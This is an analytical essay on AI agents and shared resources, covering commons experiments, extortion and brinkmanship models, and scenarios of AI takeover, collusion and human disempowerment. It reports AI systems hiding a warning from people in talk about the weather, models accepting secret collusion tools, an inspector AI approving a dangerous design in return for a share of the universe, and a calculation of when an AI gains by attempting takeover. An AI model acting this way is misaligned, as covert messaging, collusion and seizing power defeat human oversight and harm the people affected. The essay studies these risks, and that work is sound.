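The agents in those sanction experiments could use only the penalties researchers gave them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a version of GovSim make their own laws. After fishing and talking, an agent could propose a law written as a short computer program. Other software tested the law and showed the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority voted for it, the program ran in every later round. Laws could limit catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents or remove a member from the group.

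Each agent needed 7 fish per round and starved if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings. Rehm tried three lakes, with eight models and five runs of each. A run succeeded if the fishery lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved, even if the group had removed some of its members.

| Sustainable yield of the lake by the end | Total need of five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
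|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Law-making seemed to help when fish were plentiful. Rehm matched each run that had laws to one that didn't. In 12 pairs only the run with laws succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the run without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to about 21%, so the improvement is promising but could easily be due to chance.

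On the poorest lake, laws made almost no difference. The lake could eventually feed four agents but not five, so a group without savings had to lose a member to survive. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposed laws would have removed a named member, according to the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

Removal in this game served mainly to reduce the number of agents using the resource, and the removed agent need not have done anything wrong, so the results don't show that AI agents would refuse to expel an offender. In a separate test, Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 when voters were told that the removed agent would die. Procedural fairness seems to affect these agents'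 votes a good deal, and they might be more willing to remove an agent that had broken a known rule.

Many proposals were also harsher than necessary. On the poorest lake, 91 of the 118 laws that named members for removal would have removed at least two, often including the agent that proposed the law. Agents voted for a law 6% of the time when it would remove them, and only 18% of the time when it would not.

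Support for a law depended heavily on when it would take effect. Rehm took one law that an agent had written and changed only its timing. It won 8% of votes when the preview named an agent that would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. Voters had noticed the removal in the delayed version, and two thirds of those who saw a summary of it mentioned the removal in their reasons. When Rehm showed other voters the full program instead, 80% mentioned the removal, and the delayed version was still far more popular than the immediate one. Agents may find it easier to agree on a penalty before anyone knows who will suffer it, as in ordinary criminal law.

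Voting was only one obstacle. When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, every removal law took effect, but the group still succeeded in only 15% of runs on the poorest lake. Groups did better when they began with a common fund of 100 fish, succeeding in 27.5% of runs. The lake fell at most 7 fish per round short of what five agents needed, so the fund could have covered the shortfall for all 12 rounds. Most groups still failed, but in ten of the eleven successful runs, the agents shared out the fund and nobody had to leave, so they avoided a choice that groups handled badly.

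### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents see that they are destroying something they need. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, models that reasoned step by step cooperated less than ordinary ones. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens out of 20 and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. It often justified its choices with free-rider reasoning, such as that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

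Zhu and colleagues dispute the conclusion that reasoning makes models less cooperative. The reasoning models they tested refused to help when helping was a losing strategy and mostly helped once gossip made it worthwhile. Some ordinary chat models helped even when they could expect nothing in return. If Zhu and colleagues are right, better reasoning makes an agent respond more closely to its incentives, so it would protect a shared resource when the rules reward protection and exploit it otherwise.

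Results from the other games are consistent with this but don't prove it. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told their models to reason for longer, Gemini drained the energy reserve much less, while GPT and Grok did no better. On Rehm's poorest lake, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. The agents' solution was to remove members, as all eleven successful groups had done.

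These experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Many used small or inexpensive ones, because a single experiment can require thousands of decisions. The success rates may therefore become outdated quickly, as GovSim's did. The finding that incentives affect the results is likely to hold up longer, since it also appears in the mathematical models and in experiments with people.

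### From games to deployed agents

An AI agent in these games has no stake in the fish, because if it starves, a program only stops asking it for decisions. It tries to survive because the instructions or rules make survival its goal, and small changes in wording can alter what it does. On Rehm's poorest lake, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Such results can't measure a model's underlying disposition to protect a resource, and it may not have a settled one.

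This sensitivity still matters because deployed agents also follow instructions. Their developers and customers will largely decide whether the agents consider anyone else's interests. In Willis and colleagues' study, users in large groups gave up group-minded instructions because selfish ones earned more, and real customers might do the same. A developer could counter this by training a model to show some restraint whatever its user asks, at the risk of losing customers to a less careful competitor.

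Most of the games also involve only four to seven agents, often copies of one model. Copies can agree more easily, but they also make the same mistakes. If all the agents that depend on a resource misjudge how fast it recovers, none of them can correct the others. Real groups will often be larger and more varied, and each agent may lose less from the damage it does.

Some deployed programs have already harmed resources they share. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers, programs that companies were using to copy web pages as training data for language models. So many crawlers requested pages from small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. A company needs a site only until its crawler has copied the pages, and the site's owner and human users bear most of the damage. The companies running the other crawlers were competing for the same data, so they had little reason to stop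 it.

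## When can a reckless agent deter, outrun or avoid resistance?

A reckless agent can also get its way against others that have a reason to resist, unlike the companies running rival crawlers. It may frighten them into giving in, act before they are ready, or hide its plans until they can no longer stop it.

### When giving way is the better choice

Biologists study threats with the Hawk-Dove game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Maynard Smith and Price's "The Logic of Animal Conflict". Two individuals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a dove gives up as soon as its opponent attacks. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves average V/2 each. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or lose C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2.

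Suppose an injury costs more than the prize is worth, and let h be the share of hawks in the population. The average payoffs are then

Hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

Dove: (1 − h)V/2

Hawks and doves earn the same when h = V/C. If hawks are rarer than this, they earn more than doves and multiply, and if they are more common, they earn less and decline. The share of hawks therefore settles at V/C.

If the prize adds 10 to an agent's payoff and an injury subtracts 40, a quarter of the population are hawks. If an injury subtracts 1,000, only 1% are. Recklessness becomes rarer as fighting becomes more dangerous, but it never disappears, because the few remaining hawks meet doves almost every time and take the whole prize. When 1% of the population are hawks, two hawks meet in one encounter out of 10,000. Even that may be too often if a single fight could wreck the shared environment, since 10,000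 encounters would have about a 63% chance of including at least one fight.

Agents that can see a difference between themselves may avoid fights. For example, they may follow a rule that whoever already holds the prize fights for it and newcomers give way. This rule is stable because nobody gains by breaking it alone. Respect for property works much like this. But a rule that the agent with more to lose gives way is also stable, and under it the agent that depends less on peace gets the prize.

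### Brinkmanship

A threat to ruin an environment is hard to believe if the agent making it needs that environment too. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s how such a threat can still work. The agent only has to start something that might get out of hand and cause a disaster, and refuse to stop until the others give way. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper towards the edge, where two climbers roped together might slip at any moment. The climber willing to stand further down can make demands of the other.

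Suppose either of two agents would lose 10 units by giving way, and in a disaster the first would lose 1,000 and the second 200. An agent does better to hold out only while the risk of disaster multiplied by the agent's loss in one is less than 10. The first agent will therefore accept a risk of up to 1%, and the second up to 5%. If the second agent creates a risk of 3%, the first expects to lose 30 by holding out and 10 by giving way, so it gives way.

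When agents threaten to damage a shared environment unless others back down, the agent that depends on it more will usually yield first. An agent with a backup network or a private food supply therefore has an advantage. This is a serious problem for the hopeful argument, which treats dependence on the environment as a reason to resist. The agent that threatened to empty the lake in the experiments by Kulshreshtha and colleagues was making this kind of threat.

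Victims who look further ahead have more reason to refuse. If giving way once would invite nineteen more demands of the same size, the first agent stands to lose 200 instead of 10, and would accept up to a 20% risk of disaster to avoid that loss. But refusing means actually running the risk. Twenty stand-offs, each with a 3% chance of disaster, would have about a 46% chance of causing at least one.

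### Extortion in repeated games

An agent can also exploit others without risking a disaster. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way to do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most earlier research on the game had emphasised the success of cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player who looks only at the previous round can force the two players' payoffs into a fixed relationship, whatever the other player does.

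Suppose two players each earn 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and when only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. An extortioner can ensure that its earnings above 1 are always, for example, three times its partner's earnings above 1. One strategy that does this cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did, 7/26 after only the partner did, and 0 after both cheated. The partner can earn more only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's earnings three times as fast.

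If χ is the extortioner's chosen ratio, the most that each can earn per round is

Partner: (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ)

Extortioner: (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ)

With χ = 3, a partner who always cooperates earns about 1.9 and the extortioner about 3.7. If the partner always cheats, both earn 1. A partner who can't change the extortioner's strategy therefore does better by cooperating.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows that extortion fares badly once it is common. Two extortioners earn only 1 each from one another, because neither resumes cooperation after both have cheated. A player who always gives in to extortioners earns more than that, so extortion is not evolutionarily stable. Adami and Hintze also studied a related strategy that holds every partner to 2 per round. It beat the Pavlov strategy in every match,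 by about 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov players earn 3 from one another, and they eventually replaced their rivals completely, however few Pavlov players there were at the start.

Extortioners can lose ground without disappearing. In a population of extortioners with χ = 3 and agents that always cooperate, the payoffs above imply that extortioners would settle at about 44%. They lose ground only because they meet one another, so a single agent that controls something everyone needs, and has no imitators, can go on extorting. A group whose members recognise and spare each other can too. Adami and Hintze found that such a group could take over a population of cheats once it made up more than 20%, though they expected its opponents to learn to imitate whatever signal its members used.

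Experiments give mixed evidence on whether extortion succeeds. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies that make a fair split the extortioner's most profitable choice. But *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found that when whoever finished ahead won a bonus, people kept extorting and their partners gave in. Refusing to give in may therefore work poorly in a race where coming first is worth a great deal.

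### Keeping an environment fragile

An adversary may want the environment to survive for a while. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an outsider that gains whatever two players lose when their cooperation collapses. In one example, the players always cheat if each values the other's earnings at less than a quarter of its own, and always cooperate if each values them at more than two thirds. In between, cooperation lasts only while both players expect it to, which makes it easy to destroy.

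The adversary can gain 4 units by causing a collapse immediately, or 5 if it waits until cooperation has become more productive. Waiting has a drawback, because the players' concern for each other will rise above the fragile range, and causing a collapse will then cost the adversary 0.4 instead of 0.2. It can prevent this by spending 0.1 per round on keeping them in that range. If it values the next round at 95% of this one, and p is the chance that productivity rises by then, this spending is worthwhile when

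0.95 × p × 0.2 > 0.1

or when p is above about 53%. At 75%, the adversary keeps cooperation fragile and destroys it as soon as productivity rises. At one third, it saves its money, leaves the players alone and comes back later. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an adversary might be waiting until there is more to destroy.

Some agents would profit from a fragile environment but lose if it collapsed. Hirota's example is a social media platform that earns more while its users quarrel, but would lose them if the quarrels became too severe. It receives income in every round, so it could keep its users' trust low indefinitely. Hirota assumes, without measuring it, that quarrelling raises the platform's income. If the assumption is right, resistance would be hard to organise, since the platform never commits a single conspicuous act for others to oppose.

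### The odds that make an attempt worthwhile

Some reckless agents will try to take what they want by force instead of making demands. Suppose that success is worth W to such an agent, that failure costs it L, and that doing nothing is worth zero. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when pW − (1 − p)L is positive, which means when

p > L/(W + L)

If an agent would gain as much by succeeding as it would lose by failing, it needs a better than even chance of success to expect a net gain. If it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, any chance above 10% is enough. Others can increase the loss with harsher penalties, but an agent can't lose more than everything it has, and control of an environment that everyone needs may be worth many times that.

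An agent that is already in trouble is harder to deter. Suppose it would gain W if an attempt succeeded, lose L if it failed, and lose s if it did nothing. An attempt is then worthwhile when the chance of success, p, exceeds (L − s)/(W + L). With W and L both at 100, an agent that expects to lose 60 anyway needs only a 20% chance of success.

Secrecy can help a reckless agent succeed even against strong resisters. Suppose the resisters notice 80% of attempts in time and defeat 90% of those they notice. An attempt then succeeds 28% of the time, too rarely to tempt an agent with as much to lose as to gain. If better concealment cuts the share they notice to 40%, attempts succeed 64% of the time, even though the resisters still defeat 90% of those they notice.

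AI systems can already hide messages from people. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes a study in which researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft. The AI was not supposed to reveal it, but the researchers said it could talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in the company, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hidden warning and changed its investment advice.

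Deterrence also depends on how each side rates its chances of winning. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model in which two sides can either divide a stock of resources or fight over it and destroy some. If fighting destroys a fifth of the resources and both sides think their chances are even, each expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, from a war. Any division that gives each side more than 40% therefore leaves both better off than fighting. But if one side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 70% chance, they expect 48% and 56%. These add up to 104% of the resources, so no division can satisfy both.

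Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would be especially likely to disagree about who would win a conflict between them. Test scores are a poor guide to the outcome, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and both sides would have reason to bluff. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they think of AI as a mere tool. Some of this also applies to conflicts between AI systems, especially if developers keep their systems' abilities secret.

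### Surprise, cheap attacks and a head start

An attacker's chances also depend on how easy attacking is compared with defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

Their model of an invasion shows why surprise matters. In one version, an attack could come at any of ten points on a border, each side can place at most 1 unit of force at any point, and the attacker must outnumber the defender two to one to break through. If each side has 1 unit in total and the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, it places 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. If the defender had known the place, it could have stopped the attack. But if both sides have 5 units, the defender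 can place 0.5 at every point, and even a surprise attack fails.

Flaws in software follow the same pattern. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have not fixed. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defenders independently find and fix D, the attacker can expect to have A(N − D)/N usable flaws. With ten flaws, the results are as follows.

| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many, up to ten |
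|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A more capable attacker has a large advantage when defenders find about half the flaws, but almost no advantage once defenders find nearly all of them. Better AI tools should therefore help attackers at first and defenders eventually, as long as programmers don't add new flaws faster than defenders find them. Defenders would also benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

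Not every kind of attack eventually becomes harder as both sides add weapons. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and hits it 80% of the time. Then about 2 of 10 missiles get through, and about 20 of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, so in this case adding more weapons would keep favouring the attacker.

A head start matters too. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the first AI able to attack all its potential rivals, and a second one that appears later and tries to defend itself. The first wins if

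attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI is 15 days behind and a defence takes 3 days, the defence is ready after 18 days and both survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, the defence comes far too late, however quick it is to prepare.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks would be quicker to prepare than defences, and that the lag would be longer than the attack time. Either would be enough for the first AI to win. But in their basic model, an attack permanently disables any rival that has no defence ready. Defences that others had set up beforehand, such as isolated backups, would not depend on winning this race.

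### When taking is worth more than trading

Hall and Waser hoped that powerful agents would restrain themselves because others are useful partners. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied with a model of an agent that tries to make the universe as good as possible by its own standards. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions that may contain resources, and the agent can use resources from one region to improve another.

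Their main result concerns regions that the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can collect resources from such a region with a plan that returns at least as much as it uses at every step. If those resources would let the agent achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could, every best strategy includes doing something in the region that produces resources. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, provided it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

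In a small example from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, each region is a row of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it values. It can destroy one digit to gain the energy to change another. It destroys all or all but one of the digits in the region it doesn't care about, as long as there are enough zeros elsewhere to change. Adding richer regions doesn't protect that region, because the agent has no reason to take from only one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore reject the argument that AI systems would leave the Earth alone because space contains far more energy.

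Hall's own example of trade supports this reply. The worker who swaps widgets for gadgets saves half an hour of work a day, which is a good reason to trade with the neighbour instead of ignoring them. But if the worker could easily take over the neighbour's workshop and save an hour a day by using it, the worker would do better to take it over than to trade.

We can learn much less from the model about whether anyone would resist. It has only one agent, which effectively knows everything relevant and always finds the best plan. Other agents can appear only as parts of a region whose behaviour this agent can predict. They have no strategies of their own, so they can't organise, bluff or change their plans in response. The theorem also requires a plan that doesn't use up the agent's resources. If resisters could permanently destroy some of those resources, the plan might not meet that condition,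 and the theorem wouldn't apply.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade might be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people, as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In a multipolar world, an agent thinking of seizing resources has to consider whether the others would unite against it. Their model shows why an agent that wasn't worried about this would take what it could, but it doesn't address how often agents would be worried.

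### Reasons to strike first

Wenger expected mutual fear to keep superintelligences quiet. Fear has that effect if a victim can still retaliate after an attack, as nuclear powers can, but if the first strike would disarm the victim, fear gives each side a reason to strike first. Strategists call this first-strike instability, which Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish from the question of whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending.

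Suppose two agents would each earn 100 from lasting peace. An agent that strikes first earns 80, and one that is struck first earns 10. If an agent thinks there is a chance x that the other will strike, waiting is worth 100 − 90x on average, so striking is worth more once x is above about 22%. Both agents prefer peace, but each knows the other is making the same calculation, so a small rise in suspicion can start a war.

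According to the Foresight Institute, the belief that an AI will soon be able to take over the world could give other powers a reason to strike first, even if such an AI were impossible to build.

Expected changes in power create a similar pressure. An agent might have a 60% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance once a rival has grown. If war destroys a fifth of everything, fighting now is worth 48% of the original total to the agent, and fighting later is worth 24%. The rival could promise to keep sharing equally, but its promise would be as hard to trust as a leading state's promise not to trample others. Goldstein argues that sudden jumps in AI capability would make this problem worse. Some bargains would also shift power themselves. For example, an AI that agreed to let people switch it off would be weaker from then on.

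Fear of future rivals might also make reckless agents act too early. Suppose an AI gains only if it ends up in sole control, and all the competing AIs are equally likely to win the final struggle. Its overall chance is then P/N, where P is its chance of overcoming everyone who opposes a takeover now and N is the number of competing AIs. Suppose P starts at 1% and N at 1. If P doubles every year while N grows by 20%, the AI's overall chance after six years is about 21%, so it should wait. If P grows by 20% a year while N doubles, its chance falls to about 0.05%, so it should act at once.

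The AIs that improve most slowly therefore have the strongest reason to act immediately, when they are most likely to fail. Some writers on AI risk conclude that if there were many dangerous AIs, a series of early, failed attempts would warn people long before a more capable AI was ready.

How reassuring this is depends on what people learn from the failures. If a hundred independent attempts each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. If every failure led to precautions that halved the next attempt's chance, that figure would be only about 2%. A failed attempt might also do great damage. And the argument applies only to AIs with all-or-nothing goals. An AI that was content with a share of the world's resources would have something to lose by gambling, so it could be deterred in the usual way.

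### Are many powerful AIs safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would fare better if many AIs survived than if one took control. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes control, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will probably share human values, and people may be able to form coalitions with others, as small states do.

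Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how many friendly AIs people would need. With 20 AIs, there is an 88% chance that at least one is friendly and a 61% chance that at least two are. If people were safe only when most of the AIs were friendly, their chance of being safe would be less than one in a million, far worse than with a single AI. Having many AIs is therefore safer only if a friendly minority can protect people, through alliances or through laws that the other AIs also want to keep.

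The Foresight Institute considers this realistic. In its view, an agent that is small relative to the whole system has an interest in preserving the rules that let it benefit from everyone else's work. The Institute takes the United States Constitution as a model because the framers set institutions against one another instead of trying to design a perfect ruler.

The main objection to having many powerful AIs is that they might fight each other and harm people, even if none of them wanted to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that frequent conflict could make a single AI the safer choice. The amount of conflict depends partly on the balance between attack and defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces can then keep the peace.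 They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. A very large advantage for attackers makes war likely, but also quicker and less damaging to the states that fight it. Even a quick war could destroy something that everyone else depends on.

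## Would an environment kept stable for AI systems be safe for people?

Powerful AI systems might avoid such wars and stop one another from wrecking anything they all need. People would then be safe to the extent that they need the same things as the AI systems. A company that defends the local power grid because it needs electricity also keeps its neighbours' refrigerators running, but it has no such reason to defend a well that only the neighbours use.

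### What AI systems and people depend on

| Need | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | To run at all | To pump water, store food and heat homes |
| Chips and networks | To run and communicate | For payments, hospitals and many jobs |
| Enforceable agreements | To trade and keep resources | To keep wages, pensions and homes |
| Clean water | For cooling and chip-making, with some substitutes | For drinking and farming, with none |
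| Moderate temperatures | To make cooling cheaper | To stay alive and grow crops |
| Food and breathable air | Only while people do work that AI systems need | To stay alive |
| Human income and political voice | Only while people matter as customers or voters | To obtain everything else and defend it |

AI systems and people share a direct interest in electricity, networks and enforceable agreements. AI systems need food and breathable air only indirectly, because people still run the power stations, repair the cables and pay for the computing. If farming collapsed today, AI systems would soon lose their electricity too. This indirect need would shrink as robots took over people's work.

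Even a need that people and AI systems share can matter much more to one side. In *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey gives the example of waste heat. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) All human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If AI systems used sixty times as much energy, from nuclear reactors for instance, they would add about 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly the extra heating that carbon dioxide from human activity causes today. Energy use that grew by 10% a year would reach that level in 43 years. Crops and people would suffer well before computers did, since better cooling equipment can keep chips running in hot places.

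### Peaceful trade that uses up what people need

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how these interests might diverge in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, humanity dies out although no single company or AI system is responsible.

The "production web" scenario begins when companies buy software that advises managers and gradually replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind, while those that automate most trade increasingly with one another, in fields such as construction, utilities and precision manufacturing, until together they need nothing from outside. Their human workers retire on generous terms. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that it is hard to prove in court that consumers have suffered, and regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time people are sure that the companies'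 aims conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

Resistance fails in this story because the agents strong enough to resist don't depend on what is running out. The companies honour their agreements with one another, and none of them threatens another's power supply or networks. There is also no single offender to stop. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person soon rejoins them. Similarly, a company that spared farmland would lose business to competitors that didn't. He therefore suggests reducing the competitive pressure, as well as giving each AI system a strong aversion to pushing people aside.

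Ordinary property law would not prevent this outcome. Suppose ten people can pay 5 units a year to use a field that feeds them, while an automated company offers 20 to cover it with solar panels. A landlord who accepts the company's offer breaks no agreement. If the ten people own the field, they can refuse the offer, or accept it and buy food elsewhere if somebody still sells enough for 20 units.

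An automated company loyal to its human shareholders could trade just as profitably and spend its profits on what they wanted, including farmland. Competition between such companies would make their shareholders richer. The story therefore depends on the companies' software pursuing something else. Critch assumes this, since he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training. But even loyal companies might do little for people who own no shares.

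### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their protection while every institution they rely on keeps operating. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less influence over institutions, even if no AI seizes power.

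Suppose a government collects 100 units a year, 80 of them from taxes on people's work, and a strike would stop a tenth of that work. The strike would cost the government 8 units, so it would do better to grant the strikers a reform that costs 3. If AI companies later pay 95 of the 100 units and taxes on people's work bring in only 5, the same strike would cost the government half a unit, and it would do better to ignore the strikers.

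The closest real comparison is with "rentier states", whose governments rely largely on income from oil or other natural resources instead of taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the money. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in the source of a government's income. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices, schools and army, and advanced AI could remove that need too.

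Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could count on one institution to correct another. Voters might try to use the government to restrain companies, for example, but companies with most of the money could influence both politicians and the media. AI-generated culture might also change what voters ask for.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas people in real societies also organise against changes they dislike. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the prospect of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists, and could slow, reverse or redirect its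 adoption.

His objection is most convincing for the period when governments and companies still need people. The strikers in the example can win a reform at the beginning but not at the end, so people who wait for proof of serious harm before organising may have little bargaining power left.

### An agreement that leaves people out

The companies in Critch's story harm people through indifference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks superintelligent AIs would exclude people from their agreements. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals alongside humanity, and thinks the obvious equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

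His reason is that such AIs could check one another's promises. An AI's conduct depends on its code, so another AI that can reason about that code may be able to tell whether the first AI would keep a bargain. People can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. AIs might, for example, promise never to attack anyone who has verifiably made the same promise. This agreement would protect every AI able to take part, but no human. The ability to verify promises would then be the kind of clear dividing line that worried Grace.

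This ability could also defeat the common safety proposal of having one AI check another's work. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that wants to make staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips inspects the design on people's behalf. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the design. If the inspector can verify this commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it.

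McCluskey was replying partly to Yudkowsky and partly to the Foresight Institute, which hopes that AIs will restrain one another as the branches of the American government do. He expects an outcome between their two views and says he can't tell which is closer to the truth. He agrees that AIs will probably cooperate more with one another than with people, and points out that the American system works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude.

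But McCluskey doubts that AIs would soon combine their goals as completely as Yudkowsky expects. An AI's values may not exist in a form that other AIs can read, and they may be unsure which code it is running. He thinks people might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into an eventual agreement, though he is nervous about relying on this.

McCluskey compares people's prospects with those of cats and the Amish. Cats have been very good at getting people to feed and care for them, but they can't influence people's joint efforts to neuter them. The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, can negotiate lower medical fees because they credibly promise not to sue. They are thriving in North America but could not keep their culture going in Europe. He concludes that checks between AIs would "at best leave humans in a precarious position".

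McCluskey sees more promise in precautions against collusion proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler. Developers would have several different systems suggest answers and others criticise those answers, give each system only the information its task requires, and keep it from remembering earlier tasks. McCluskey gives such ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

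The critics would need to differ from one another. A single critic, like the single informer in Grace's account, could expose a deceptive plan, but copies with the same blind spots might all miss it.

### Secret alliances between today's models

Today's AI agents can't verify one another's promises by reading code, but many will join a secret alliance if offered one. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in four-player games either private communication with a partner or private strategy advice. They told the agents that this would be unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted almost every time. The other two always refused that offer, but often accepted when it was described neutrally, with no mention of unfairness. In trial games with four small models, the allies did much better than the other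 players.

This is limited evidence about how AIs would treat people, because all the players were AI agents and could lose only points. The ten models also accepted nearly every fair tool the researchers offered, so some may accept whatever a game makes available. The instructions strongly affected some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice 14% of the time instead of 100%.

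Collusion also requires a partner that agrees. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 often invited a model that always refused, and most of their proposed alliances never began.

### When no AI is on people's side

Having many AIs can help people if a friendly minority can protect them, but it is less clear that numbers help when no AI is friendly. If twenty AIs divide the world's resources and each uses its share for something worthless to people, people are no better off than if one AI had taken everything. Rivalry might keep each AI from pursuing its goal to an extreme, or might produce some healthier mixture of goals, but there is no obvious reason the mixture would include farmland and clean air.

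The more AIs take part in a joint takeover, the less each would gain. One of twenty equal partners would get only a twentieth of what an AI would get by taking control alone. That share might not be worth the risk for an AI that already does fairly well in a world run by people.

A world of many AIs also gives people more than one chance to design them well. If a single AI will control everything, its makers have to succeed the first time. With many AIs, developers can learn from the faults of early systems, and well-designed AIs can help contain bad ones.

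Some writers on AI worry that competition would gradually undo this advantage. Suppose that half of all AI-controlled resources belong to AIs that spend part of their income on people, so their holdings grow by 9% a year while the rest grow by 10%. The AIs that help people would control 29% of the total after a century and about 1% after five centuries, even if nobody attacked them.

AIs might also settle their rivalry by dividing resources in proportion to power. The agreement could last a long time, because no AI would expect to gain by fighting. But if people's share were also proportional to their power, they might get almost nothing.

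### Why AIs might protect people too

AIs might still find it hard to separate their own security from people's. Hanson and Grace expected shared law to protect the weak partly because others would fear being robbed next. AI systems could have good reason for this fear, since newer models quickly overtake older ones. An AI that helped abolish the rights of weaker agents might soon become one itself. That risk would discourage it if it cared about its own future and did not expect its successors to look after its interests.

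Hanson and Grace also wanted alliances to include both people and machines. In a dispute between two companies that both rely on people and AI systems, each AI's most useful allies could include people who have money, votes or control of a power station. An AI that proposed to exclude all people would be asking its allies to give up some of their partners. This protection would weaken if people became less useful as allies, as they do in the account by Kulveit and colleagues.

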